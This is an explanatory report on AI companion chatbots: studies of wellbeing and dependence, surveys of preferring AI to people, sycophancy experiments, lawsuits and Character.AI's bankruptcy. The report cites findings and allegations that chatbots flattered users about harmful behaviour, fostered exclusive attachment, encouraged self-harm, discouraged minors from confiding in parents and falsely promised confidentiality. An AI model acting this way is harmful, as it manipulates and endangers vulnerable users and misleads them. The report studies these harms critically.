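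Only 12% said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Among those who donated chats, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. Many of these people were playing romantic scenes for fun, so having a conversation classed as companionship doesn't necessarily mean that someone is looking for company.

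People who mainly wanted companionship had lower wellbeing than other users, with a coefficient of −0.48. The difference was larger among those who used the chatbots more intensively and those who confided in them more. When the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions or chats instead of their stated reason, they still found lower wellbeing, but the difference no longer grew with heavy use or confiding. In the survey, intensive use in general was associated with higher wellbeing, so time spent on the app does not explain the result.

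The same pattern could arise even if companions had no effect. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are lonely and have an average wellbeing of 3.5, while the other 800 average 5. Companionship appeals more to lonely users, so 60 of them choose it, compared with 60 of the other 800.

| Main use | Lonely users | Other users | Average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | 60 | 60 | 4.25 |
| Anything else | 140 | 740 | 4.76 |

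Companionship users could score about half a point lower on wellbeing even if the chatbot had no effect on them. In that case, a chatbot that raised every user's wellbeing by 0.2 points would still leave them 0.3 points lower. If the loneliest people also chat and confide the most, the gap will be widest among heavy users. Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to want companionship from a chatbot. They acknowledge that low wellbeing may lead people to use companions, rather than result from using them.

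One of their findings counts against the idea that companions make up for a lack of friends. People with few close relationships had lower wellbeing, and there was no sign that the gap was smaller for those who used chatbots for companionship. But we don't know how these users felt before they started, so we can't tell whether they would have been worse off without the chatbot.

Following people over time gives slightly better evidence. For *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), much of the same team surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person and had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers accounted for their initial wellbeing. However, only the second survey asked about time with other people, so some users might have turned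 to a chatbot after losing touch with friends during the year. How intensively someone used the app at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later.

More than 60% of the original group also did not take the second survey, mostly because they had left the platform the researchers recruited from. Heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to take it. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can show what happened to someone who dropped out, such as a heavy user who made friends and stopped answering surveys.

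*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) examined the Reddit posts of people who had started using companions such as Replika. The researchers matched them with similar Reddit users who had not, and compared how each group's writing changed. If posts expressing loneliness rose from 4% to 7% among companion users and from 4% to 5% in the matched group, this method would attribute two percentage points of the companion users' three-point rise to the companion.

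One study found that companion users wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts after taking up a companion, though also more about other people. In interviews, users described emotional validation and a chance to rehearse social situations, according to a summary of the study in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026). Matching makes the users and the comparison group alike before anyone takes up a companion, but it doesn't rule out that a bereavement led someone both to download Replika and to write about being alone. People may also write more openly about loneliness once they have found a forum where others do.

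### How many users become emotionally dependent?

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, a post OpenAI published in October 2025, estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. OpenAI wrote a guide distinguishing healthy use from worrying patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and then estimated how often signs of attachment appeared in real conversations. The company warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in the method could change the figures considerably.

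Out of 100,000 users, 0.15% is 150 people flagged. If the method wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 unattached users, about 100 of those 150 would be mistakes. It could also miss people, since someone who depends on ChatGPT every night may never say so in words a classifier would recognise.

OpenAI's earlier work gives an idea of how such a classifier works. Phang and colleagues had a language model answer set questions about more than three million conversations, such as whether ChatGPT had used a pet name, so that no employee had to read them. They looked closely at about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of them rarely or never showed a given emotional sign. In the top tenth, such signs appeared regularly, and for a few people in more than half of all conversations. Over three months, most users' conversations stayed about as emotional or became less so, but a small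 group's became more so. The researchers did not know enough about these users' lives to say why.

The 0.15% figure and the 23% in Kirk and colleagues' trial measure different things. OpenAI looked for signs of attachment in people's messages, whereas the trial counted anyone whose sadness at parting rose as their enjoyment fell.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when the results are grouped by the length of time they cover. A conversation may make someone less lonely that evening without changing how they answer a questionnaire three weeks later. Long-term use may also cause harms that short trials miss. In the deactivation experiment, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but how long they spent on it each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the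 years, which a four-week trial with new users would not capture.

The participants also differ. Most people in the randomised trials had not sought out a companion chatbot, and 72% of those in the MIT and OpenAI trial had never used one. An isolated person has more relief to gain from a chatbot, and perhaps more to lose if it replaces the few people they still see. De Freitas cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves. Even if only some of them were right, such an enormous benefit to a few people would barely show up in a trial that reported average loneliness.

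Finally, the chatbots were designed for different purposes. De Freitas mentions a six-week study in which a companion designed for wellness improved students' wellbeing, whereas Replika did not in Guingrich and Graziano's trial. Jessie comforted people mainly by making them feel heard. The friendliest chatbots in the UK trials also claimed to have feelings and sought to become close to users, who grew more attached without any benefit to their health. This suggests that a companion could provide much of the relief by listening warmly, without presenting itself as someone who needs or loves the user. None of these trials tested warm listening separately from expressions of need or love.

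## Do people come to prefer AI companions to other people, and what follows if they do?

A chatbot that makes someone feel heard may ease their loneliness for an evening, but it could also make them less interested in other people. This worry combines three claims: that people say they prefer AI to human company, that they confide in it first, and that they see less of other people. Any one can be true without the others. A teenager who tells a chatbot about a panic attack at 2 a.m. may still like her friends better and see them every day.

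### How many people say they prefer AI?

In the survey that addresses this question most directly, Elon University asked 1,000 American adults who use chatbots for social or emotional purposes whether they would generally rather talk with AI or with friends and family (Rainie and Husser, 2026). Friends and family were the choice of 59%, while 27% valued both about equally and 11% chose AI (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026). These users make up 27% of adults online, so about 3% of adults online use chatbots this way and prefer AI.

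The sample includes people who used a chatbot only for entertainment, and preferring AI to people may be more common among those who treat a chatbot as a friend. Many users also rated AI above people in some respect without preferring it overall. For example, 39% said it understood them better than most people do, and 20% said it was at times more reliable than friends or family.

Teenagers gave similar answers. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, carried out for Common Sense Media, a charity that studies children's use of technology. In the survey, 10% found conversations with AI companions more satisfying than those with real-life friends, 21% found them about the same and 67% found them less satisfying. The researchers asked everyone this question, including the 28% who had never used a companion,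 so some of the answers must be guesses. Robb also told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have counted ordinary chatbots as companions, despite the definition in the questionnaire.

Surveys of romantic use tend to ask about ease and understanding. Gill's *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection* cites a report by Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, which found that around a third of men aged 18 to 30 had used an AI romantic companion. Half of young men found such companions easier to talk to, and a third said that theirs understood them better. But people can find something easier without wanting it more, just as they may find a stranger on a train easier to talk to than a spouse.

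Some people may prefer AI because they have little choice. Gill also cites a British survey by the charity Internet Matters, in which a quarter of vulnerable children said they would rather talk to AI than to a real person, compared with 12% of other children. A quarter of the vulnerable children said they used chatbots because they had nobody else to talk to.

### Who hears about a problem first?

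Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey in which 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 said whom they would talk to first about their feelings or personal problems. Most (56%) chose a trusted adult, 32% chose a friend and only 5% chose an AI chatbot. Among the children who used AI, 37% had discussed such things with it at some point, so most of those who confide in a chatbot would still rather talk to a person first.

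Unhappy children were much more likely to choose the chatbot. It was the first choice of 16% of those who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, compared with 2% of those who rated it at 9 or 10. The survey can't show whether unhappiness leads children to prefer the chatbot or the preference makes them unhappy, but a company that increased this kind of use would disproportionately reach unhappy children.

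Kim (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* ("I like you better than people"), reports a far higher figure from a South Korean poll of 1,110 young job-seekers. When they had a worry, 26% turned first to generative AI, 31% to friends and 18% to family. A recruitment company ran the poll, and many of the worries may have been about job applications, where a chatbot can be more useful than a parent.

In the survey of American teenagers reported in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), 33% of the 758 companion users had at some point talked to an AI companion instead of a person about something important or serious. Half of this group had done so only once or twice. Common Sense Media's summary describes the group as a third of teens, but only companion users answered the question, and the group makes up about 24% of all the teenagers surveyed.

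Three American polls from May and June 2026 included questions about secrets. The table compares Elon's results with those in YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30* and DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | What they had told a chatbot | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | US adults | A problem or secret they had not told anyone else | 13% (23% of those under 30) |
| DuckDuckGo | US adults who use AI | Something they had withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist | 32% |
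| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes | Things they would not tell other people | 39% |

DuckDuckGo's question is broad enough to include someone who asked a chatbot about a rash and didn't mention it to a colleague. The company sells privacy products, so it has a reason to emphasise how much people reveal. DuckDuckGo ran the poll itself and did not weight the results, according to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026). YouGov's question is stricter, and its 1,126 respondents include people who don't use AI.

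None of these polls shows whether people would have shared their secrets with someone else if they hadn't told a chatbot. The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people’s relationships* (2026) describes YouGov's younger respondents as confiding in a chatbot "before telling a person", but YouGov asked only whether they had told anyone else. Some may have gone on to tell a friend, and others might have told nobody. One person in the Elon survey said they put on a fake smile for friends and family and told the chatbot how depressed they really were. The chatbot may not have replaced a conversation with the family, because this person might never have told them.

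### Do people see less of each other?

Most young users haven't given up their friends. In the American teenage survey, 80% of companion users spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and 6% spent more time with the companions. In Gallup's survey of 16 countries, around 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Since 33% had an AI companion, at least 26% had both, which is nearly four in five of those with a companion. These figures don't show whether people saw their friends more before they started using AI companions.

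In the year-long study of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, people who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively than average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. That reduced contact was associated with wellbeing only about 0.02 standard deviations lower. Even if the chatbots caused all of this difference in wellbeing, the average effect would be small.

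The same study offers some evidence that companionship can grow out of other uses. Among the 331 people still using chatbots a year later, the number who described their relationship with the chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start also used them more for companionship later. But these counts leave out the 108 people who had stopped, so they don't show what usually happens to a new user.

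Experiments are better at separating cause from coincidence, but their results conflict. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks saw other people more, but few had used the assistants for company. A three-week trial of chatbots that gave personal advice found no change in time spent with others. De Freitas considers it an open question whether AI replaces human company, partly because some of the main studies lack a comparison group that didn't use AI.

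### How could a companion change what people expect of each other?

People who use AI companions might see their friends just as often but enjoy it less. A chatbot answers immediately, even when a friend would be at work. The user doesn't have to comfort it in return, and if it mostly agrees with them, there's little need to compromise or make up after a quarrel. Chen and Hiniker suggest that people who get used to such one-sided relationships may find the demands of human ones more burdensome. One woman they interviewed said that talking to her AI companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend.

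Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested part of this idea in five studies with 3,075 people. They instructed GPT-4o to affirm the user's views in the sycophantic version and to set out several perspectives in the neutral version. A second pass removed any validating language from the neutral version's replies.

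In one study, 592 people each described a personal problem and named someone they would normally discuss it with. After talking to a sycophantic version of a chatbot, they expected that making that person understand would take more effort (by 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations). The second result suggests that chatbots could displace some conversations simply because people who have already talked a problem through may not raise it with someone else.

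The researchers then followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic version:

- felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people, with a gap of 0.13 points on a seven-point scale instead of 0.56
- came closer to wanting the chatbot's advice as much as that of friends and family, narrowing the gap by 0.37 points
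- rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 instead of 5.70
- spent about as much time with other people

The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers registered that measure as exploratory. They also compared sycophantic AI only with a neutral chatbot, so it isn't clear whether it leaves people less satisfied than no AI would. The effects on the study's main measures were no stronger among people with weak social networks. That counts against the idea that only isolated people are susceptible, although isolated people might still lose more if they turned away from their only friend.

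Another 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one as the chatbot they most wanted to continue with. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality might therefore do little to protect them, because many would choose the flattering one.

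### Does flattery make people less willing to apologise?

The best-known experiments on this question are in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They first compared replies from 11 leading language models with replies from humans, and found that the models affirmed users 49% more, even when users described unethical or harmful behaviour.

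The team then ran three experiments with more than 2,400 participants. According to The Next Web, a single interaction with a sycophantic chatbot made people more certain they were right and less willing to take responsibility or make amends. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person involved or consider their point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its replies more highly and said they were more likely to return to it, even though it made them less willing to apologise. Training on user reactions would therefore tend to reward sycophancy. The researchers argue that anyone can be susceptible, not just vulnerable people.

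These experiments measured people's intentions immediately after a conversation, and someone who felt vindicated then may still have apologised later. In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues also did not find that one conversation with sycophantic AI, compared with a neutral chatbot, made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. If Cheng's team compared sycophantic AI with a chatbot that encouraged people to question themselves, that encouragement could explain some of the gap between the groups.

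These conversations can hurt a user's partner, even one who never uses a chatbot. The Next Web describes Lindsey Hall, a Texas writer who discovered that her boyfriend had been complaining to ChatGPT about their relationship and had written that he wasn't proud of her. She felt she was dating both him and a robot. He might have complained to a friend instead, but a friend who knew her could have defended her.

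### What can teenagers' own accounts show?

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examines how young people on Reddit describe relying too much on AI companions. The researchers searched 895,600 posts from 260 communities for relevant terms, then used a language model to identify those probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. The final collection contained 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. The researchers used software to group the quotations by topic, then read and interpreted the groups themselves.

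In several of the accounts, users describe experiencing the proposed mechanisms. One user said that a chatbot gave them most of what they wanted, which made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. Another used a companion almost every day, which cut into their sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. A third felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it wasn't real.

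Other accounts describe the opposite. One user practised romantic conversations with an AI and gained the confidence to tell a crush about their feelings. Another found it less awkward to try out different pronouns with a chatbot than with a person, and this helped them understand their gender. Some people used role-play to describe panic or painful experiences that they couldn't yet discuss directly.

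These posts show that such experiences happen and how the people involved explain them. They can't show how common the experiences are, because the search gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, and the language model that extracted quotations was instructed to prioritise dependence, loneliness and the replacement of human support. A teenager who used a companion for a month and got bored would have had little reason to post, and the search might well have missed the post if they had.

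The posters' ages are also uncertain. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model classified as written by teenagers matched the researchers' reference labels, but those labels were also based on clues in the text. When a user blames a chatbot for their high expectations, the only evidence of the cause is the user's own claim. The accounts are most useful for deciding what to measure in a representative survey, such as whether users feel guilty about seeing other people.

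### What does one person's withdrawal cost others?

Social contact usually needs two people to be available at once, so a person who withdraws also gives their friends fewer chances to talk. Suppose two friends are each free and willing to talk on 80% of evenings, independently of each other. They can talk on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of evenings. If both start spending some evenings with an AI companion and their availability falls to 70%, they can talk on only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Reducing each friend's availability by an eighth therefore reduces the number of evenings when they can talk by almost a quarter.

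If only one of them withdraws, the figure is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. The other friend, who may never have used a chatbot, also loses an eighth of the contact. That friend now has fewer good alternatives to a screen. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this would make them willing to tolerate a more moreish app.

Real friendships are more flexible than this, since the friends could agree on a fixed evening or ring someone else. A companion used only at 3 a.m. may not reduce someone's availability at all. Chatbot use could even increase contact between friends. If practising with a chatbot made a shy person available on 90% of evenings instead of 80%, contact would rise to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and the friend would benefit too.

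Zhang and colleagues suggest that communities could lose some trust and mutual help if many people moved their attention from each other to AI. They draw on the political scientist Robert Putnam, who argued in *Bowling Alone* (2000) that taking part in social life sustains both. Their study followed individual users and did not measure effects on those users' friends or neighbourhoods, so their suggestion remains conjecture.

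Claims that AI companions will reduce marriage or births are even more speculative. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had become less concerned with finding a human partner, but one interview can't establish a trend. A fall in marriages wouldn't by itself show that chatbots were responsible, because social life was already changing before ChatGPT existed. Gill cites figures showing that the share of American men with no close friends rose from 3% in 1990 to 15% in 2021.

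A better test would randomise whole groups of friends, perhaps by asking everyone on some university corridors to give up companion apps for a term. Researchers could then see whether people who had never used the apps also spent more time with others. Experiments that randomise people individually can't detect this effect on non-users.

### What is lost, and who might gain?

The sociologist Sherry Turkle made a broader case against artificial companions in *Alone Together* (2011), warning that sociable machines may offer "the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship". For Turkle, those demands are part of what makes friendship valuable. A friend who sits with someone in hospital has given up an afternoon and may have been through something similar. Neither is true of a chatbot, which has no life of its own.

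The relationship researchers Margaret Clark and Judson Mills describe close relationships as communal, meaning that people respond to each other's needs without keeping a strict account. A companion chatbot can send messages asking for comfort, but nobody is better off when the user provides it. One respondent in the Elon survey wrote that AI doesn't get self-worth from how they feel about it and that "giving to others is a very important element in real relationships".

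This is a strong objection to replacing a good friendship with a chatbot, but many users aren't making that choice. Another survey respondent was very isolated because of their health and relied on AI for their social needs. Gill cites research in which autistic boys and young men, and some with ADHD, used companions to soften social rejection or rehearse encounters that made them anxious. Someone who is ashamed of a problem may find it easier to tell a machine about it first.

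Some people seem to benefit from practising social skills with a companion, at least by their own account. In the American teenage survey, 39% of companion users said they had used skills they practised with AI in real life, including 11% who had used them to apologise or resolve a conflict. Most (60%) did not use companions for practice. De Freitas also cites a six-week study in which students who used a companion felt more connected to their university. But practice with a chatbot that always gives way is poor preparation for a real argument, so the benefit probably depends on how readily the chatbot disagrees.

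Ashleigh Golden, a clinical psychologist quoted by The Next Web, says AI can help someone turn a messy feeling into something they can raise with their partner. Keven Cotton, who works for a theatre company in Washington, used ChatGPT to understand how he and his wife might have misread each other in a disagreement. He said therapy had taught him to use it this way instead of looking for validation. People who haven't had therapy may find this harder.

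People who confide only in a chatbot also have nobody who can act on what they say. One person in the Elon survey valued AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". That freedom may allow people to speak at all, but it also means that nobody comes to check on them. Still, 39% of the American children who had discussed their feelings or problems with AI said that a chatbot had told them where they could get mental health support, as did 48% of those who were often or sometimes lonely.

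## What do lawsuits and service closures show about the most dependent users?

Several families have sued chatbot companies after a child who confided in a chatbot died by suicide or was otherwise harmed, and state governments have since sued too. People in that much trouble are too rare to affect the averages in a four-week study, so court records are one of the few places to learn about them. Evidence also comes from how users respond when a company changes or closes a chatbot they depend on.

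### The first family lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that the app's chatbots drew him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Her evidence included his chats and his journal. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) summarises her case and adds that he became withdrawn within about two months of starting to use the app, and that one chatbot encouraged him to be exclusive to it.

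The company argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this at that early stage and let most of the case go ahead. She let Garcia treat the app as a product where her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling tested Garcia's legal theory, not her facts. Character Technologies settled her case and several others in 2026, as Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, so no jury weighed the evidence, although one did in the Los Angeles social media case.

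Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They blame GPT-4o's memory, human-like expressions of empathy and tendency to agree, which they say made him dependent on the chatbot. They also accuse OpenAI of cutting safety testing short to release the model before a rival product. They cite months of his chats, along with records from OpenAI's moderation system, which they say flagged hundreds of his messages without ending the conversation.

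OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, it said that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. Both sides rely on the same chat logs. The company had already acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, the kind that a dependent user has. A month after the family sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response to his concerns about children, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

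### What the states allege

In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not Julian De Freitas, the researcher who studied farewells). The state objects to characters that imitate people convincingly, with some claiming to be real despite the app's disclaimer. It also objects to characters from children's cartoons, characters that call themselves therapists, and weak age checks and content filters.

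Kentucky quotes Character.AI's founders to argue that they knew the risks. Both had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google held back from the public. In a 2023 interview, Shazeer said that large companies worry about products that can say anything, and that he wanted to build Character.AI and "launch as fast as we can". His remarks show he was in a hurry, but they are weaker evidence that he foresaw what would happen to particular users.

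Kentucky had blacked out much of the material from company records, and it released the missing passages in October 2026. In them, the state alleges that some chatbots encouraged users to harm or starve themselves, as Horwitz (2026) reports in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. The conversations date from 2025, after Garcia's lawsuit had warned the company of the danger. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, notes that the circumstances are unclear and that the state does not give the users' ages, though it says some were children. Oberoi tried to get the app to behave this way and could not, but by then the company had added safeguards. Character Technologies says it "always prioritized safety for all users". The court has not yet decided the case.

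Kentucky also argues that Section 230, which protects social media companies from liability for their users' posts, does not apply because the company's own model writes the chatbots' replies. This argument is simpler than the one over infinite scroll, but less simple for Character.AI than for ChatGPT, because users write the descriptions that many Character.AI characters follow.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT in June 2026. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects the suit to serve as a model for later plaintiffs and to show lawmakers what they might prohibit, even if Florida loses.

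On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts, but all accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safer than it was, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. The alleged harms include dangerous medical guidance, reinforced delusions and unhealthy emotional dependence. Arizona, which makes the most direct claim about engagement, alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and prolong conversations. It also alleges that the chatbot encouraged minors to reveal personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents or friends.

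The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). OpenAI points to its existing protections and says it keeps strengthening them. The courts have made no findings on these claims. Iowa is relying on its consumer fraud law, which could make its case easier to win than a family's. A state can often win a consumer fraud case by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that the product caused a particular death.

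### Why a case cannot show how common a harm is

Lawyers choose clients whose stories are severe and well documented, so a list of lawsuits is a sample of the worst outcomes. The list leaves out people who used the same chatbot without trouble, people the chatbot helped, and people it harmed who never sued.

Cause is just as difficult to establish. Suppose an app has 20 million users, and one in 10,000 of them would have a severe mental health crisis in a given year whether or not they used it. That is 2,000 people, many of whom will have told the chatbot how they felt. If the app raises the risk by 10%, there will be 2,200 crises, 200 of them caused by the app. There is no way to tell from these totals which 200, and any one of the 2,200 people has only about a 9% chance of being in that group.

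A civil court usually asks whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. On these figures alone, all 2,200 claims would fail, even though the app had badly hurt 200 people. A shocking chat log could also win a case for someone who would have had the crisis anyway. Chat logs are still better evidence than social media cases usually have, because they record what the product wrote and when, although they don't show what the person would have done without it.

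Lawsuits are more useful for finding out what a company knew. A court can order it to hand over internal documents that could show whether anyone chose a manipulative feature on purpose. But settlements often keep such documents private, and those that do come out are usually extracts that one side has picked.

### When everyone loses the same companion

Companion users have been through several natural experiments, in which a company altered a chatbot for everyone at once. The timing of such an alteration is unrelated to any one user's life, so if users' moods change suddenly, the alteration is the likely cause. The effect of losing a companion is harder to isolate when a person chooses to leave, because they may have left because their life had changed.

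In February 2023, Replika blocked erotic role-play with its characters. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied the reaction on Reddit in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Many users felt that their companion had become someone else, and those who felt this tended to mourn the old companion more and value the new one less. A journalist who covered the change recalls in *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* that some users had serious romantic attachments and were distressed when they could no longer flirt.

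Some of this was probably ordinary anger from users who had lost something they paid for. People who post in a Replika forum are likely to be more attached than most users. The following month, the company restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before the change, so its most attached customers had enough influence to get a restriction reversed.

OpenAI had a similar experience in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After protests, it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. It withdrew the model again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the demand, because most people use ChatGPT for free and could no longer choose GPT-4o.

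In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied people who had close relationships with general-purpose chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. They collected 41,867 posts and comments from the Reddit community r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. Participants found changes by AI companies more disruptive than the opinions of their friends, their online community or the public. Many tried to recover a companion after an update by writing new instructions for its behaviour or moving it to another company's chatbot.

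These people's relationships depended on decisions they could not influence or predict. But the sample leaves out anyone who moved on easily. The survey also shows how hard dependent users are to study, since the researchers discarded most of the 502 responses as spam or otherwise unreliable.

Distress at losing a chatbot doesn't show that using it was harmful, because people also grieve when a good friend moves away. To find out whether the chatbot had been bad for them, researchers would need to compare how the same people were sleeping, working and seeing friends before they lost it and six months later.

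### Character.AI's ban on chat for minors

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, starting in late November. The company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were more conservative in many respects than those of its peers, as quoted by Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Teenagers could still use other features, such as Stories, in which they set up scenes between characters.

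Kentucky says much of the danger remains despite the ban because some stories involve romance and violence, and because children can get around the age checks by entering a false birthdate. A television team reported in December 2025 that its researchers had got past the checks this way.

Researchers could use the ban to answer questions they can't answer from lawsuits. Users a month short of 18 lost their companions, while users a month past 18 kept theirs, and the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Researchers could compare the groups' sleep, loneliness and time with friends over the following months. Teenagers who lied about their age would make any effect look smaller. Researchers would also need help identifying and contacting users from the company, which is now dealing with more urgent problems.

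### Does engagement pay?

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it said it had built "a large and engaged user base" but could not generate enough cash. It blamed high costs and potential liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs.

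Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, an investment research note, estimates that it had about 20 million monthly users and recurring revenue of only $30 million a year. If all the revenue came from $9.99 monthly subscriptions, about 250,000 people were paying, or roughly one user in 80.

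Kentucky cites a report that people spent more than 2 billion minutes a month chatting on the app. The company took in $2.5 million a month, or about $1.25 for every 1,000 minutes (nearly 17 hours) of conversation, and was losing 40 to 45 cents a month on each user. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from different dates and the losses include legal fees.

A companion company's computing costs rise with every conversation, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026), so an engaged user who pays nothing is an expense. By May 2026, Character.AI had tried to change this by filling its app with advertisements and replacing models that users liked. One user told 404 Media that the new model felt "lobotomized". The changes removed some of what had kept people using the app and did not save the company.

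Engagement may still be profitable despite the bankruptcy. Sacra notes that Replika has far fewer users but earns more from each because it relies more on subscriptions, and it puts Chai's revenue at about $40 million. Computing is also getting cheaper, and the same note says Character.AI's own service halved its cost per unit of text in January 2026. The companies most likely to survive are those that get attached users to pay, and the collapse of a rival with millions of free users may encourage them to concentrate on attached users. That could create a stronger incentive to exploit vulnerable users than when the aim was simply to maximise minutes.

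### Who gets the conversations?

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company incorporated on 13 November, won the app, its AI models and its user accounts at an auction on 1 December 2026. Its bid was worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The judge, Brendan Shannon, allowed it to make the opening bid only after Character Technologies agreed to reveal who was behind the company. The backer is Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré. Disney is paying $20 million to license some of the technology, but not the app or users' chats.

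The cash comes to roughly $1.20 for each of the approximately 21 million American accounts, even if the brand and models are worth nothing. According to a California press release reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the company has linked each chat to a user's profile, and its data include risk scores for users it had flagged. These scores might help a company protect someone in distress, but they might also help an unscrupulous one find people who can't stop chatting.

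A group of 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, asked the court to reject the sale as proposed. They point out that the company told users it did not sell personal information, and they want any buyer to keep the original privacy commitments. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts that chatbots also promised privacy. In a test by consumer groups, a character posing as a therapist said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a legal right to the data it used to train its models.

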